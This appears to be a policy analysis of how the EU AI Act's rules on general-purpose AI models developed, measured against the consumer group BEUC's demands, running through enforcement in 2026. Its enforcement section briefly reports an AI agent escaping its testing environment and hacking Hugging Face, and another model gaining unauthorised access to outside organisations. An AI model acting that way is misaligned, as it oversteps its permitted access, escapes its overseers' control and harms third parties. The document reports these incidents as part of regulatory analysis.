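The card is also of limited use for the companion chatbot in the earlier example, because it describes the underlying model before anyone has given the chatbot its personality. It might warn that the model can produce manipulative language, but a user who feels guilty about logging off is unlikely to read the warning and could do little with it.

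The plan would have had some value even without penalties. The authority was to publish suspected violations, and a developer that sells to banks or hospitals has good reason to avoid being named. Consumer law also gives some codes of conduct legal force. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a company may be misleading consumers if it advertises that it follows a code but breaks a firm and verifiable commitment in it, and this influences their decision to buy.

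Both mechanisms depended on someone noticing a breach. The reporting channel was for companies, and the non-paper did not mention consumers or their organisations. A business customer might notice that a model card was incomplete, but might not want to report a developer it depended on. A developer with few business customers would face little of this pressure. Consumer organisations also could not have brought collective actions under the Act over a breach of the code.

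Self-regulation would therefore have worked best between companies with similar knowledge and bargaining power. BEUC was right to distrust the plan on behalf of consumers, who had neither.

### The presidency's draft of 28 November

The Commission had already proposed a compromise on 19 November that kept the tiers but weakened the duties. It used model cards for documentation and introduced non-binding codes of practice, and Taylor Wessing noted that it did not mention sanctions. The Parliament was willing to accept a code if it came with some basic obligations, according to Agence Europe's *'AI Act', European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. It also wanted binding rules on testing, cybersecurity and environmental impact for models with systemic risk. At a technical meeting on 27 November, the Spanish presidency replied that it did not intend to go beyond codes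 of conduct.

The compromise it sent to the ambassadors the next day went further than that. The presidency told them that it contained "only very limited obligations", but the Council of the EU text placed those obligations in the law. Every provider of a general-purpose AI model would have to:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods;
- keep technical documentation, including information on training data, computing resources and test results;
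- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its limits and meet their own duties;
- adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content;
- mark the model's output so that machines can detect it as artificial.

Providers of models with systemic risk would also have to assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The AI Office, now placed within the Commission, could enforce the rules for models.

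The draft kept the model card as a possible format for the documentation and made the code a means of showing compliance. If the Commission approved a code of practice, authorities would presume that a provider following it met the duties it covered. A provider that didn't follow one would have to show another adequate way of complying. The draft accepted "self- or co-regulatory instruments" for this purpose, so companies would still have considerable influence over the details. The Commission could invite providers to help write the codes, while civil society organisations "may support the process".

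That partly answered BEUC's objection because companies' duties were no longer voluntary, but companies would help decide what those duties meant in practice.

The draft set two thresholds for systemic risk. One was training compute above 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations, and the other was 10,000 registered business users in the EU. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would therefore need about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, less than a third of the compute threshold. As in the October plan, a provider could contest the classification and the AI Office could add models below the thresholds.

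The draft dropped October's test based on end users, so a chatbot's popularity with consumers would no longer bring extra duties by itself. It also defined systemic risk by harm to society as a whole, including national security and public health. If the small companion chatbot firm had trained its own model, it would have had to document and evaluate the model and mark its output, but it would not have had to stop the chatbot from making its users feel guilty.

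## The December 2023 agreement and BEUC's verdict on it

The fifth trilogue began at 3 pm on 6 December 2023, and its first sitting lasted 22 hours. Agence Europe reported that the negotiators had settled the rules for general-purpose models by the end of that sitting, and that the Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed" over the codes of conduct that France, Germany and Italy wanted. Negotiations on the rest of the Act continued until late on 8 December, and the institutions announced the deal the next day.

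The Parliament succeeded in making the duties binding, but their content came more from the Spanish presidency's tiers than from Article 28b, which would have required every foundation model provider to identify and reduce risks.

### The rules in the published Act

The Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal in July 2024. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, every provider of a general-purpose AI model must:

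- keep technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs by copyright holders;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

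The first two duties do not apply to a provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its parameters, unless the model has systemic risk.

Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out. They must evaluate the model, including by red-teaming, and assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

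The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, a tenth of the threshold in the presidency's draft of 28 November. The 500-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would have fallen below the draft's threshold but exceeds the Act's. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, quoted in the European AI & Society Fund's *European Civil Society on the AI Act deal*, said that only OpenAI's GPT-4 was known to exceed the Act's threshold at the time of the deal. Google had not disclosed how much computation it used to train Gemini. The Commission can add models below the threshold, using criteria such as the number of users, and a provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk.

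As in the November draft, a provider may follow a code of practice or show another adequate way of complying. Under the Act, a provider can rely on the code only until a harmonised European standard exists. The AI Office supervises the models, and fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The published Act differs in places from the political deal. Two days after the announcement, Meyer (2023), in *A lot of people aren’t happy with Europe’s new AI Act*, reported that documentation duties would cover both foundation models and the general-purpose systems built on them, but Article 53 covers only the models. Meyer also listed energy efficiency among the rules for systemic-risk models. The Act only requires the technical documentation to include energy consumption, and this applies to ordinary models too.

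The Act puts more models in the upper tier than the November draft would have, but it places fewer requirements on providers of ordinary models. The draft would have made every provider evaluate its model with standardised methods. Article 53 of the Act requires providers to document evaluation results but does not separately require them to carry out evaluations.

### BEUC's press release of 9 December

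BEUC called the result "underwhelming" on the day it was announced. It welcomed the ban on social scoring, which it considered demeaning and discriminatory. It also welcomed the right to complain to a public authority and the possibility of collective redress when an AI system causes mass harm. Pachl added that AI used in insurance would count as high-risk. The published Act limits this to life and health insurance.

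BEUC's criticisms went beyond the rules for models. It objected that emotion recognition, which it called invasive and inaccurate, would remain legal, and said the Act's focus on high-risk systems would leave virtual assistants and toys with built-in AI "basically unregulated". It also objected that the models behind systems such as ChatGPT would not need an independent third-party audit and that their transparency requirements were too weak for public scrutiny. Pachl said that ChatGPT and Google's chatbot Bard would not get "the guardrails necessary for consumers to trust them", and complained that the EU was relying on companies' goodwill.

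She ended by asking authorities to enforce the Act properly and to use product safety law, consumer law and the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) as an additional safety net.

Industry groups thought the deal went too far. DOT Europe (2023), an association of internet companies, called it a significant departure from the Act's risk-based design. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, predicted an "exodus" of European AI companies and talent, according to Meyer. BusinessEurope (2023), the employers' federation, accepted that Europe needed rules but worried that a rushed deal would create legal uncertainty and hold back investment. Criticism from both sides is little evidence of who was right, because companies mostly objected to any regulation of models and BEUC to what the Act left out.

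### Testing the criticisms against the articles

BEUC was right about audits. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate models with systemic risk, but they can do this themselves, and providers of other models have no such duty. The closest thing to an audit is Article 92, which lets the AI Office evaluate a model. The Commission can appoint independent experts for this and demand access to the model, including its source code. But the AI Office may evaluate a model only to investigate systemic risks, or to check compliance when the provider's documents are insufficient. This power is most useful once someone has raised a concern, while a routine audit can also find faults that nobody suspects.

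The complaint about transparency also holds. Providers give technical documentation to the authorities and other information to companies that build on the model, with trade secrets protected in both cases. The public gets the training summary and a list of systemic-risk models. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* notes that the Commission must publish this list under Article 52(6). A parent could not learn from either document whether a chatbot is likely to give a child dangerous advice.

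Pachl's remark about goodwill fits the systems built on models better than the models themselves, whose providers have legal duties and face fines. The European Commission says in its guidance on the Act that systems outside the regulated categories need not meet any of the Act's requirements, and that these made up an estimated 85% of all AI systems when it prepared the proposal. Their providers can follow voluntary codes. Companies can still argue that a system on the high-risk list is not high-risk, but they must document their reasons.

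The rules on disclosure, detectable output and harmful manipulation apply to virtual assistants, but little changes for the companion chatbot firm in the earlier example. If the firm trained its own model, it would have to document the model and publish a training summary. It would not have to stop the chatbot from making users feel guilty about logging off unless the manipulation fell under the ban, which requires significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it.

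BEUC correctly described the deal's rules on emotion recognition. The Act bans it at work and in education, except for medical and safety reasons, and classifies it as high-risk elsewhere.

### What became of BEUC's demands

The table compares the demands BEUC made during 2023 with the published Act. It includes the demand for an audit, although BEUC raised that most clearly after the deal.

| BEUC's demand | Result | What the Act provides |
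|---|---|---|
| Duties for generative AI outside high-risk uses | Partly met | All general-purpose models have duties, but only those with systemic risk must have their risks reduced |
| The same duties for small and large companies | Partly met | Article 53 has no exemption for small companies; the heavier duties depend mainly on compute |
| Duties in the law itself | Met | Articles 53 and 55, with fines under Article 101 |
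| No release unless identified risks can be mitigated | Not met | Providers of systemic-risk models must mitigate those risks; others have no such duty |
| Deployers monitor the effects on consumers | Not met for everyday chatbots | Monitoring duties apply to high-risk systems |
| Public risk assessments, with a plain version for consumers | Not met | Only a summary of training content is public |
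| Independent audit of models | Not met | The Commission may appoint experts to evaluate a model |
| No self-exemption from the high-risk rules | Not met | Article 6 allows it if the provider documents its assessment |
| Right to complain to an authority | Met | Article 85 |
| Right to go to court against the authority | Not met | Left to national law |
| Collective redress | Met | The Act joins the laws that consumer organisations can enforce through representative actions |
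| Right to know about high-risk systems and have their decisions explained | Largely met | Articles 26 and 86, for most listed uses |

BEUC did better on consumers' rights than on companies' duties, which limits the value of collective redress against chatbot providers.

The right to complain has a further gap for general-purpose AI models. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes enforcement as a hybrid system shared between the member states and the Commission. Article 85 complaints go to national authorities, but the Commission enforces the rules for models. Companies that build on a model have a formal right to complain about its provider to the Commission's AI Office, but consumers do not.

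### How much BEUC changed

No public evidence appears to link a particular provision on models to BEUC's lobbying. The outcome is a poor guide to BEUC's influence, because on most points BEUC asked the negotiators to keep what the Parliament had already adopted. The result could have been the same if the Parliament had only been defending its own mandate.

The demands on which BEUC went further than the Parliament are a better test of its influence. None of its July demands on public risk assessments, monitoring by deployers and unmitigated risks became a general rule for generative AI. The Act also includes tiers, which BEUC had objected to.

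Many other groups wanted similar things. Shrishak made the same point as BEUC about missing third-party assessments, and AlgorithmWatch had sought much broader obligations on general-purpose AI. It credited the advocacy of civil society as a whole for a different part of the deal, the mandatory assessments of how some high-risk systems affect fundamental rights.

BEUC's influence is most plausible on collective redress. BEUC had asked for it in its memorandum to the Spanish presidency, and its members are among the organisations that would bring collective actions. But the Parliament wanted it too. BEUC may also have helped keep the Parliament from giving up binding rules in November, though a legal text would not show that kind of influence.

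### The Code of Practice

The AI Act left much of what the model duties mean in practice to the Code of Practice, which BEUC helped draft from September 2024. The third draft, published on 11 March 2025, contained two commitments for all providers, on transparency and copyright, and 16 more for providers of systemic-risk models, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*.

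In its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (1 April 2025), BEUC praised the openness of the experts who chaired the drafting and welcomed a commitment to keep a model's documentation for ten years after its withdrawal. But it found "significant shortcomings" and focused on transparency and the list of systemic risks. BEUC accepted that the code could not go beyond the Act, but argued that the Act left "ample margin" for better consumer protection.

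The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, shared this concern about the list. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), it objected that the draft made assessing many risks to fundamental rights optional. The drafters had argued that other laws dealt with these risks better, but CDT replied that those laws did not cover the risks arising from the models themselves.

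The final code, published on 10 July 2025, partly addressed the critics' concerns by requiring signatories to consider fundamental rights when they identify a model's systemic risks. But it lists only four risks that all signatories must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The last concerns influence over large populations or important decision-makers, so it is a poor fit for a chatbot that exploits lonely users one at a time.

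The code came closer to BEUC's position on outside scrutiny. Its safety and security chapter commits providers of systemic-risk models to having qualified independent evaluators test those models, in addition to the providers' own testing. A provider can skip this if the model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already been through the process, or if the provider searched early and found no suitable evaluator. Signatories must also publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Neither commitment applies to models outside the systemic-risk category, and the provider chooses and normally pays the evaluator, so this still falls some way short of the audit BEUC wanted.

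Signing the code of practice was voluntary. The first signatories, in the summer of 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the two companies most closely associated with the campaign for self-regulation. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the Act, which has applied to providers of new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models placed on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply.

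### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the Commission proposed to simplify the AI Act in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Omnibus left the duties on models largely unchanged. The Commission's edition of the Act, updated to 27 July 2026, marks the passages that the Omnibus changed, and none are in Article 53. The changes the Commission described mainly concerned high-risk systems, whose rules it wanted to delay. It also proposed that the AI Office oversee systems built on general-purpose models, which would bring some chatbots and their models under one supervisor.

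BEUC and 33 other organisations and individuals warned that removing Annex I would stop the Act from applying directly to many industrial and consumer products. Annex I links the Act to EU product safety laws, including those for toys, so the warning concerned one of the gaps BEUC had complained about in 2023. On 15 July 2026, BEUC joined another appeal to keep medical devices in the Act.

### Enforcement since August 2026

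The Commission gained its enforcement powers over models on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, noted that a provider can be fined just for refusing a request for information. Two weeks earlier, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) had set out the details of Article 92. The Commission can demand the same access to a model as the provider's own employees have. When it appoints an outside expert, it must consider the expert's contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

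Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The requests covered security, how providers monitor their models' use, and external evaluation, which was the subject of BEUC's main complaint about the model rules. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. The AI Office also opened a complaint tool and a channel for whistleblowers.

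The first serious test of the EU's AI rules concerns two incidents from that summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026), the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient.

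It is unclear whether the Act covers what happened. Article 2(8) excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, and the definition of a general-purpose model contains a similar exception (AGORA, *EU AI Act*, 2024). Lawyers have argued that the Act therefore does not cover the incidents. But Article 55 requires providers to address systemic risks that "may stem from the development" of their models. That wording would mean little if everything before release were exempt, though it leaves open whether the Act applies when the model was never released.

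The Commission has at least sounded willing to use its powers. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November it asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected and what they had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The same newsletter described an open letter in which three civil society groups, joined by researchers and members of the Parliament, warned that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations and asked the EU to build the capacity to check them. Their warning is close to Pachl's complaint about goodwill, which does fit the model rules here. The AI Office has only about 40 people in its AI safety unit, which limits how much it can verify.

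### Using other laws

Pachl's call for other laws to act as a safety net was partly met on 31 August 2026, when the EU placed ChatGPT under the stricter rules of the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms and search engines. Pachl had not named this law. ChatGPT was the first chatbot to face those rules, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026).

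Services on that list must assess and reduce risks to users, including children, and must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. ChatGPT will therefore get an outside audit, but it will check OpenAI's compliance with the Digital Services Act, which does not regulate how a company builds or trains a model. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface concluded that neither that law nor the AI Act can replace the other, and that the Commission's two enforcement teams should connect their risk assessments (cited in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

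The stricter rules start at 45 million monthly users in the EU. A companion chatbot with 200,000 users is far below that.
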